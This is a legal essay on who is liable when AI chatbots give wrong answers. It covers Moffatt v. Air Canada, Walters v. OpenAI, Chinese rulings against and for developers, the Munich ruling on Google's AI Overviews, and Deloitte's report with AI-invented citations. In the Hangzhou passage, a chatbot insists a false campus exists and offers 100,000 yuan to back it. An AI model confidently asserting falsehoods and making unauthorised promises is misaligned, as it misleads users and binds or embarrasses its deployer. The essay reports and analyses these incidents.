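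## Moffatt v. Air Canada: the business answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. The facts were much like those of the coat shop. Unlike Steven Howe, who had a professional duty to check what his software wrote, a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about fares has no such duty and usually knows less about the rules than the airline does.

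### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at a bereavement rate, a reduced fare for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The site's chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the same reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not accept such requests once the travel was complete.

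Moffatt booked full-price flights both ways and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

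Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The damages should have been C$670.88 on the decision's own figures. Rivers made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in Air Canada's favour.)

### The five elements of the claim

Rivers treated the claim as one for *negligent misrepresentation*, though Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. This is liability for careless false statements, and it has five elements.

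| What Moffatt had to prove | How the evidence met it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Air Canada's own web page contradicted it, and an employee had admitted that it was misleading |
| Air Canada was negligent | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
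| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site less accurate than another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if the full fare had been the only option |

The finding of negligence has the least support. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not discuss how it was built or tested. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the chat took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot on hundreds of fare questions, including Moffatt's, would have a better argument that it had taken reasonable care.

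### Why Moffatt did not have to check

Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule. According to Bristows' *AI chatbot flies solo and Air Canada foots the bill*, Moffatt didn't click the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

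This is a good answer, because Moffatt would have learned only that Air Canada contradicted itself by reading both the chatbot's answer and the linked page. Moffatt would have had to call the airline to find out which was right. Moffatt did call that day to ask how large the discount was, and there is no evidence that the employee said anything about late claims. It also makes sense for the company that wrote the policy to do the checking, because Air Canada could correct the answer once for everybody, while a customer who clicked the link would have protected only themselves.

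The reasoning depends on both statements coming from the same company. Someone who instead asks ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares has an obvious reason to trust the airline's page more. Rivers also didn't mention any warning beside the chat that its answers might be wrong, so the decision doesn't show what difference a warning would have made.

### What the decision leaves open

The tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its decisions don't bind other courts, in Canada or elsewhere. Moffatt is famous partly because so few decisions address the same question. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* describes it as apparently the only authority directly on point and notes how little reasoning it gives for the duty of care.

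Air Canada also claimed that its tariff, the standard terms on which it carries passengers, protected it. That defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant pages, so a company that did submit its terms might do better. The tribunal did not consider the chatbot's supplier, and it had no reason to decide whether Air Canada could recover the C$812.02 from a developer.

### Later rulings and guidance

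A German court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares Moffatt with a May 2026 ruling of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors. Its chatbot described both as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither was. A consumer association sued to stop the claims.

Aesthetify replied that an outside contractor had built the chatbot, that its source material was accurate, and that it worked autonomously. The court held the company responsible anyway. After the association complained, Aesthetify had added an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The court took this as evidence that the company had enough control over the chatbot. This reasoning relies a little on hindsight, since a filter is easy to write once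 somebody has pointed out the error, but Aesthetify could have found the error beforehand by asking the chatbot about its doctors.

The association sued under unfair competition law, so it didn't have to show that any patient had lost money. It won an order against repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

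Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes much the same view in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It expects businesses to test agents before use and to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agents' exchanges with customers. One of its examples is a refund agent that sometimes overlooks the shop's extended returns period. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

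The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce was more cautious about private claims for damages in its July 2026 statement. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as the business's own words. But in judging negligence, the taskforce would look for carelessness in design, testing and deployment instead of focusing on the output. If English courts agree, a wrong answer alone won't prove negligence, and a customer will need evidence about the chatbot that only the business or its supplier has. Enyo Law adds that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf.

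Warnings may also weaken a customer's claim. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a provider is less likely to count as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it doesn't review that output. But Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings do little to help people spot wrong answers, so a shop could use a warning to shift some of the loss onto its customers without making them much better at avoiding it.

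As of June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling. But California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars Air Canada's main argument. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker notes that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and that the statute does not create strict liability. In China, a Hangzhou court ruled against the customer and refused to enforce a chatbot's promise.

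### Deloitte's unchecked report

A business can also issue AI output under its own name without customers seeing it generated. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

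The following month, a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about the references, in a message included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a law journal article that appeared not to exist, and gave a real article the wrong title.

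Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte staff did not say AI was the cause when they apologised for the faulty citations.

Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but maintained that its findings were unaffected. It repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

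Deloitte was clearly responsible because it had sold the report as its own work. The job was an independent assurance review, so careful checking was much of what the department had paid for. Yet both the firm and the department missed the errors, and an outsider who knew the literature found them.

### How contracts pass on the loss

The department had a simple claim for its money because the final payment depended on a report that met professional quality standards. A business that buys a chatbot may have much less to rely on. A *warranty* in the contract lets the business claim if the supplier's promise turns out to be false. A *liability cap* limits how much it can recover. An *indemnity* is one company's promise to cover the other's losses or costs, for example when a third party sues.

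Suppose the coat shop's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for months, and honouring it costs the shop £50,000. If the supplier warranted that answers would match the shop's policy but capped its liability at a year's fees of £12,000, the shop would recover £12,000 and bear the other £38,000. With no warranty, the shop would probably bear the whole loss unless it could prove that the supplier broke another duty.

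OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, which leaves a business close to that second position. The customer also has to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over the customer's application. Deloitte has a different kind of protection. Its letters to the Australian department include a notice that its liability is "limited by a scheme approved under Professional Standards Legislation". Such schemes cap the damages that members of a profession have to pay.

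A&O Shearman calls the companies between the model developer and the customer the "squeezed middle". Customers can claim against these companies, which may be unable to recover the loss from their own suppliers. Negligence law may not help, because the Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested enough.

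Some deployers can still recover part of what they pay. A hospital can't delegate its duty to keep patients safe, so it could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step. It could then ask a court to make the tool's developer contribute, though Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* cautions that the contract between them may limit or rule out that claim.

Bristows advises companies to agree in the contract who pays when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. A large airline may be able to negotiate this, but a small shop that signs up online will mostly get the supplier's standard terms.

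### Should the law treat a chatbot as the company's agent?

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) generalize from the outcome of Moffatt, arguing that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in them, and it has to honour contracts that a human agent signs in its name. If the company could escape liability by giving the same work to an AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff even when the AI made more mistakes. Schneier and Sanders are content with full liability even though it might make some AI services unprofitable.

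In law, however, an agent is a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that *agency* is a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act for them, and a chatbot can't agree to anything. Under English law, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This *vicarious liability* requires an employee who is personally liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore rejects vicarious liability for the acts of an AI tool.

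This changes who pays when the deployer has been careful. A shop is liable if its assistant carelessly tells a customer that she has 60 days, however well it trained him, but if a well-tested chatbot makes the same mistake, a customer suing for negligence may get nothing.

Schneier and Sanders are proposing what the law should be, so the objection applies mainly to their way of making businesses liable. A legislature could make businesses liable for their chatbots' statements without calling the chatbots agents, and Rivers held Air Canada responsible by treating its chatbot as part of the website. It is less clear that liability would influence a deployer's software as it does its staff. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may fail for AI systems that make decisions people can't interpret and act at great speed and scale. A shop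 can warn an employee who keeps misquoting the refund policy, but it has to find and fix the fault in a chatbot.

The principle is also uncertain when the customer has an AI agent. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. They plainly think it should. But such an agent buys on the customer's behalf, so under ordinary agency rules the customer could have to pay. To put the loss on Visa, they would have to show that the company that supplies a shopping agent, rather than the person who tells it what to buy, "deploys" it.

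## Walters v. OpenAI and the Hangzhou ruling: warnings protect the developer

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own fare rules. When someone asks ChatGPT a general question, no airline or shop is involved, so the obvious company to sue is the developer, which has usually posted a general warning in the chat. In 2025, courts in the US state of Georgia and in Hangzhou, China, considered the legal effect of such warnings, and both ruled for the developer.

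### How ChatGPT came to accuse a radio host

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated American radio shows about gun rights and is a media spokesperson for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a 2023 lawsuit that involved the foundation but not Walters.

The ABA Journal reports that when Riehl first gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, it replied that it couldn't open it. According to the AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT also warned him that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. After more queries, it made up a plausible summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money, just as DeepSeek-V3 made up Adam Kalai's birthday.

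Riehl had good reason to doubt the accusation. He knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings about it. He also sat on the foundation's board, so an embezzlement case against its spokesperson would have surprised him. Mind Matters' *How Not to Sue AI for Libel* (2025) adds that he already had the real complaint. He established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation.

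### Why OpenAI won

The court initially refused to dismiss the case, but on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ended it without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent reasons for the ruling, which concern meaning, fault and damages.

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as a statement of fact. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had received repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT could produce fiction, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* notes that she considered this ground sufficient by itself.

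Walters had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued instead that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". Goldman (2025) quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

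She also found that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to prevent errors and warn users as "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary.

Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. The law sometimes presumes that a defamatory statement did harm, but his concession defeated that presumption. Cason added that presumed and punitive damages would both have required proof of actual malice, since the accusation involved a matter of public concern.

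The grounds relied on the warnings to very different degrees.

| Ground | Role of the warnings | What else it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| No defamatory meaning | Large | Riehl's experience and disbelief, and what ChatGPT told him about the link and the dates |
| No negligence | Small | Walters gave no evidence of the proper standard of care |
| No actual malice | Moderate, as part of OpenAI's precautions | OpenAI's unchallenged evidence about reducing errors |
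| No recoverable damages | None | Walters's concession and his failure to request a retraction |

OpenAI would probably have won without any warnings, since Walters had neither a loss nor evidence of negligence. The law firm Benesch nevertheless reads the order more broadly, as finding that ChatGPT's output carried no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly tells users that answers may be inaccurate. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the order more accurately, citing both the warnings and Riehl's admission that he didn't believe the output.

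Two of the warnings, ChatGPT's replies about the link and the dates, also concerned this particular lawsuit and gave Riehl a reason to doubt this summary. By the definition used here, the error was at least partly flagged, so the order offers little guidance on errors accompanied only by a general disclaimer.

Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT about a job applicant, reads a false claim that she once embezzled money, and hires someone else. The warnings are the same as in Riehl's case, but this reader believed the answer and the applicant lost a job. As a private person, she would need to prove negligence rather than actual malice. She never saw the warnings, and she may never learn why the employer turned her down. If she did sue, the Georgia trial court's order in Walters would not bind the judge.

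### The campus that did not exist

A user, rather than an affected third party, brought the Hangzhou case. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that the university didn't have. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted its mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

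He sued, though he claimed only 9,999 yuan. He said that the answer had misled him, that he had missed a chance to apply, and that he had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his rights. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

The court first considered whether the chatbot's promise bound the company. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a legal commitment, so the chatbot couldn't make one itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The court added that the company hadn't used the model to convey an intention to pay, and had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. Ordinary business custom also gave Liang no good reason to rely on such an offer.

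The Hangzhou ruling may not help a shop whose chatbot misquotes its refund policy. The company in Hangzhou ran a general-purpose app and had no policy of paying people for wrong answers that the app could have been relaying. A shop that sets up a chatbot to tell customers its refund terms is using software to convey its own intentions, and customers have much better reason to believe what it tells them. Jake Moffatt's claim also didn't depend on a promise, since the tribunal awarded damages for a careless misstatement.

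### A service, with a three-part duty of care

The court then held that the chatbot was a service and not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It gave four reasons:

- A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- Text is not usually dangerous in the way that would justify strict liability.
- The company couldn't adequately foresee or control what the model would generate.
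- Strict liability might burden the industry and hold back its development.

The argument about control is open to dispute. No company can predict every answer, but the developer chooses the training, the safeguards and the interface, and nobody else in the case had nearly as much control. Strict liability also requires manufacturers to pay for defects they couldn't have found in the individual item. The distinction between services and products isn't inevitable either, since the EU's revised product liability rules cover standalone software.

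Fault was especially important because Liang complained of lost opportunities and wasted expense, which lawyers call *pure economic loss*, rather than damage to his body, property or reputation. The court held that such losses alone don't show that the company acted unlawfully, so Liang had to identify a duty that it had breached.

The court described a duty with three parts, listed below with details from *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

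| Part of the duty | What it requires | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal and harmful content | Strict review | The campus was false but not illegal, and no law required the company to guarantee accuracy |
| Limits of the service | Prominent notice that answers may be wrong, and a timely, explicit warning when personal safety or property is at stake | Notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface were enough |
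| Accuracy | Technical measures that are standard in the industry, with stricter demands in fields such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship | The company used retrieval-augmented generation and several layers of safeguards |

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the Zhejiang newspaper that the review duty concerns results, so a company is at fault if its model generates prohibited content. The accuracy duty concerns effort, and a company that takes the right measures has met it even if an answer is wrong.

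The rule about timely warnings is the most useful part for a person deciding whether to check. It requires the developer to treat some questions as more serious than others, but not to warn about a particular answer. According to the newspaper's account, the rule also covers situations involving "major interests". Choosing a university could plausibly be one, but the court accepted standing notices.

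Liang also gave no evidence of harm, such as a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false information about the campus had not materially affected his decision. His claim would therefore have failed on both points even if the company had been careless.

### What the warnings did in each case

In Georgia, the warnings affected how a reader could reasonably understand the accusation, and they counted as evidence of OpenAI's care. In Hangzhou, the court required developers to warn users. A Chinese developer that posts a warning but makes no effort to ensure accuracy would fail the Hangzhou test. Cason's first ground, by contrast, could protect an American developer from a defamation claim without any inquiry into accuracy, as long as the reader was as sceptical as Riehl.

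Both courts judged errors that the reader had caught. Riehl disproved the accusation the same day, and Liang argued with the chatbot until he had evidence from the university. Neither claimant proved a loss. The rulings therefore don't settle what a court should do when a warned user believes a wrong answer and suffers serious harm. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers raise this question, asking what further safeguards developers would owe to children, elderly people and users with mental health problems.

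Both courts also compared the developer's precautions with those of its industry. Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. The comparison also makes it easy for the whole industry to leave errors unflagged, because a developer that doesn't mark doubtful answers meets the standard if no leading chatbot marks them. A claimant would do better to show that a practical alternative exists, such as Google's 2023 button for checking an answer against the web. Walters presented no such evidence.

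### Is a general warning enough?

A general warning is true, takes almost no effort to add, and covers questions that nobody anticipated, which matters for a product that people can ask about anything. The legal scholar Xue Jun, quoted in 浙江法治报 (2026), considers it neither realistic nor reasonable to make developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but expects them to warn users against blind trust. A senior judge of the Hangzhou court went further in a comment on the case, writing that the public should treat chatbots as tools for drafting and looking things up, not as authorities, and should verify their output with several sources.

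Following that advice takes a lot of work. If each check takes three minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who checks everything spends an hour for every error found. Flags as good as those in the first coat-shop example would cut that to about ten minutes. Without them, most users will check very little and trust the rest.

A warning is also a poor guide to what readers believe. Shaw and Nave's participants usually followed the chatbot's wrong advice, even on puzzles they could easily have checked. Cason's reasoning fits Riehl, who was sceptical, but a court that applied it to every user who had seen a disclaimer would assume more doubt than most readers have. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this type of lawsuit is pointless.

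The chatbot's other statements can also undercut the warning. Liang saw notices that answers might be inaccurate, but he also saw replies insisting that this answer was right and offering 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. A reader could reasonably give more weight to that specific assurance than to small print under every reply. The court treated the offer as a possible contract and found that he couldn't rely on it, but the offer arguably still bears on whether the notices were adequate.

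A rule that a general warning is enough would give developers little legal reason to build anything better than that warning. It might even discourage them from flagging doubtful answers, because if a developer flags some answers, a user who sees no flag on a wrong one can argue that the developer led her to trust it.

The warning still has some value despite these objections, because it is fair to expect someone who has read it to check a university's website before choosing where to study. But the objections suggest that a warning should count as one precaution among several, as it did in Hangzhou, and should count for less when the developer could have flagged the answer in question. It should count for least against someone like the job applicant, who had no chance to read it.

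A lawsuit in San Francisco may test whether warnings protect the developer when a user says an answer caused harm. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes an expert who expects the court to ask whether ChatGPT was defective or the owner used it improperly, and whether any blanket warnings were sufficient. The court would also weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product.

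### North American suits with stronger facts

Other claimants have avoided some of Walters's weaknesses. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over false statements in its AI search answers. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the company alleges it lost customers. If it can prove that, it will have shown two things Walters did not, that readers believed the statements and that a loss followed. Google could still argue that it took reasonable care, so Wolf River will need evidence about Google's precautions, which Walters never supplied about OpenAI's.

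The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has also sued Google. Its AI search summary wrongly described him as a sex offender, and a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert. Unlike Riehl, the organisers acted on what they read. MacIsaac couldn't have prevented this by checking the summary, because he hadn't done the search.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. He had earlier sued Meta and settled. Settlements create no legal rule, but they show that a claimant can get something from a developer without a court first deciding how much its warnings protect it.

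### The Chinese court that ruled against Baidu

Chinese courts have already held one developer liable for a hallucination. In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for himself on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its AI answer falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a formal letter and complained repeatedly through its hotline and a government hotline, but the claim never fully disappeared, according to the Chinese legal news site 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026).

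Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that a neutral technology provider shouldn't be liable for them. The courts disagreed and found Baidu at fault for damaging Li's reputation. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, damages for distress and an apology posted on Baidu's home page for eight months. He got a written apology but no money, because the technology was still new and Baidu had taken some steps to correct the problem afterwards.

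This outcome is compatible with the Hangzhou ruling, since both courts required fault. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, also reports that the court didn't impose strict liability. But the facts were much worse for Baidu. Li complained of harm to his reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than the chance to save time and money. Baidu also had his complaints, so it knew which statement was false and about whom. A warning to people searching for a lawyer would have done little to protect Li. Baidu's reported defence didn't rely on one, so the case doesn't directly decide how much a warning would have helped.

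Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues that Baidu could have taken precautions because a false criminal record is an obvious danger. Other Chinese scholars propose lighter checks for everyday information and much stricter ones for words such as "crime", where the developer would have to consult an authoritative database or several independent sources. This is a practical way to limit the burden on developers, who would have to verify a prison sentence before attaching it to someone's name and photograph but not every statement about a campus.

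The remedy may have created a new problem for Li. 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he confirmed receiving Baidu's apology, but said its AI now seemed to block his name. Blocking a name prevents false statements about its owner, but also true ones that a lawyer looking for clients may want people to find.

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026), written for the privacy association IAPP, compares *Walters* with two Chinese rulings and a German case. It concludes that courts increasingly expect AI providers to manage the risk of hallucinations. That conclusion fits the Hangzhou court's duty of care better than it fits *Walters*, where the outcome depended heavily on the claimant's weak evidence. The German example goes furthest, since a Munich court has held Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI search summaries (UTS, 2026).

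China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. They cover AI-generated false information, deepfakes and unfair algorithmic pricing, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* advises companies that their safeguards and technical records matter well before a dispute reaches court. Such records would help a developer show that it did more than post a warning.

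A Beijing court also held that people who publish AI output remain responsible for verifying it. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* reports that the court rejected the defence of someone who had published defamatory material and blamed the AI that wrote it. Under the court's rule, Riehl himself would have been responsible for the embezzlement story if he had printed it.

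## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews: readers need not check

The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou gave weight to warnings that AI answers may be wrong. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich expected less of readers in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above the ordinary search results. The court ordered Google to stop associating two publishers with subscription scams (LG München I, 2026). Google argued that readers could check the summary by opening the links beside it, but the court replied that this did not relieve Google of responsibility for the summary.

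### What the overviews told people

The claimants in case 26 O 869/26 were a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The publishing house sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, somebody searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. Google's AI Overview began, in PPC Land's translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It said that customers unknowingly signed up for paid subscriptions, that the company frequently changed its name and that complaints went unanswered, and it advised readers on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text, which added that the company billed people after phone calls that never took place.

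The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publishers. The publishers gave the court a sworn statement that they had no connection with those companies, and Google offered no evidence of one.

The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyer resubmitted it through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overviews later changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

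Google was both developer and deployer here. The publishers were affected third parties, and they could do nothing to make readers check.

### The older rule for search engines

Under German law, a person or company can demand that someone stop violating their rights without proving carelessness. The law distinguishes a *direct interferer*, whose own conduct causes the violation, from an *indirect interferer*, who contributes to a violation by someone else. Courts had treated search engines as indirect interferers because they help people find pages that others wrote.

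In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet sensibly, and that a general duty to check pages could threaten the search engines' existence. A search engine also has no contact with the authors of those pages, so it usually can't investigate their claims. In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, because Google's own software forms them, but had required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

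Google relied on both decisions. The 2018 rule would have given it a good defence, because nobody could tell at a glance that the publishers had no connection with the scam companies.

### Why the court did not apply it

The Munich court's first reason was that Google's AI had written a text of its own. A results page shows links and short extracts, but the overview answered "Yes", arranged the material under headings that none of the sources used, and added advice. The court attributed this text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. It called Google the "provider", a term it took from the EU's AI Act.

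That reason alone would cover every AI Overview, including a faithful summary of somebody else's false article. The court gave the most weight to a second, narrower reason. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the scam companies or accused them of changing names, so Google could hardly claim to be passing on other people's statements.

The third reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. They couldn't sue the law firm, because its article was about another business. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, a false claim that took some investigation to disprove could stay online. This is a strong argument against limiting Google's duty to obvious cases, but a weaker one for making Google responsible before anybody complains, because a duty to investigate every serious complaint would also give victims a remedy.

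The court added that the policy behind the 2018 rule didn't apply. People need search engines to find things online, but they can manage without a summary because the links are still there. Google argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but didn't substantiate this.

The ruling also covers some claims that may have had a basis online. Google pointed to customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court accepted that some statements, such as the claim that the publishers couldn't be reached by phone, might have come from reviews, but held that Google had adopted them by rewording them as its own. Because these statements damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown people weren't enough. An overview that reported only that some reviewers had complained about unanswered calls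 might have been easier to defend.

Google also had weaker free-speech protection than a human critic would. The court treated the claim about "dubious business practices" as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. But this opinion rested on a false connection, and the court called it "the result of an algorithm" rather than a view held by a person. The court also regarded AI search as mainly a commercial activity.

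### "Users can check"

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can compare it with the linked pages. The court was willing to assume this, but held that a speaker is generally liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it.

The Munich court relied on a principle from press law about the "front-page reader", who reads the cover of a magazine but not the article inside. If the cover makes a complete statement on its own, the publisher is responsible for it, even if the article gives a more accurate account. Courts have also applied this principle to teasers on websites and in apps. The Munich court extended it to AI Overviews because a reader can understand one without opening any of the links.

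The analogy is fair, even though a magazine publisher writes both the cover and the article and can make them agree, while Google doesn't write the linked pages. Google does control the summary, which was the part that was wrong.

The court also found that the overview gave readers no reason to check. Google had labelled it as an AI overview, and a three-dot icon opened a box with more information about the source. But the summary itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

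This finding doesn't settle what would happen if Google marked doubtful claims. If Google noted that the cited article doesn't mention the publisher, people would read the accusation differently, much as ChatGPT's replies about the link and the dates gave Fred Riehl reason to doubt its story about Mark Walters. A general warning should count for less than a specific note like this.

Finally, the court said the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people generally regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link. This is slightly overstated, because a summary can still save time for someone who checks only the one claim that matters to them. But Google's defense was that people could read the sources, even though the feature is meant to spare them from doing so.

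Many people don't check AI Overviews against their sources. PPC Land cites research on 300,000 search terms in which clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) refers to studies in which users almost never clicked on an overview's sources. Someone who never opens a source can't have compared the answer with it, though these figures don't show how many people believed a wrong answer.

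Readers also have little to lose by believing a false accusation. Someone considering a subscription to a railway magazine who reads that its publisher runs scams can buy a different magazine, while the publisher loses the sale and probably never learns why. Checking might take longer than the choice is worth to the reader, so even a reader who understands the risk of error may reasonably decide not to check. This is a good reason not to make the publisher's protection depend on readers.

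The ruling concerns what Google owes to the people and companies its AI describes. A reader who lost money by following a wrong overview would have a different claim, and a court might well consider the reader's failure to check.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

The AI start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi checked whether the answers were correct and whether the pages Google linked supported them. According to The Decoder, overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 model were correct 91% of the time, but the linked pages didn't support 56% of the correct answers.

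The second figure matters more for Google's argument that users can check. For 1,000 answers, the results work out roughly as follows.

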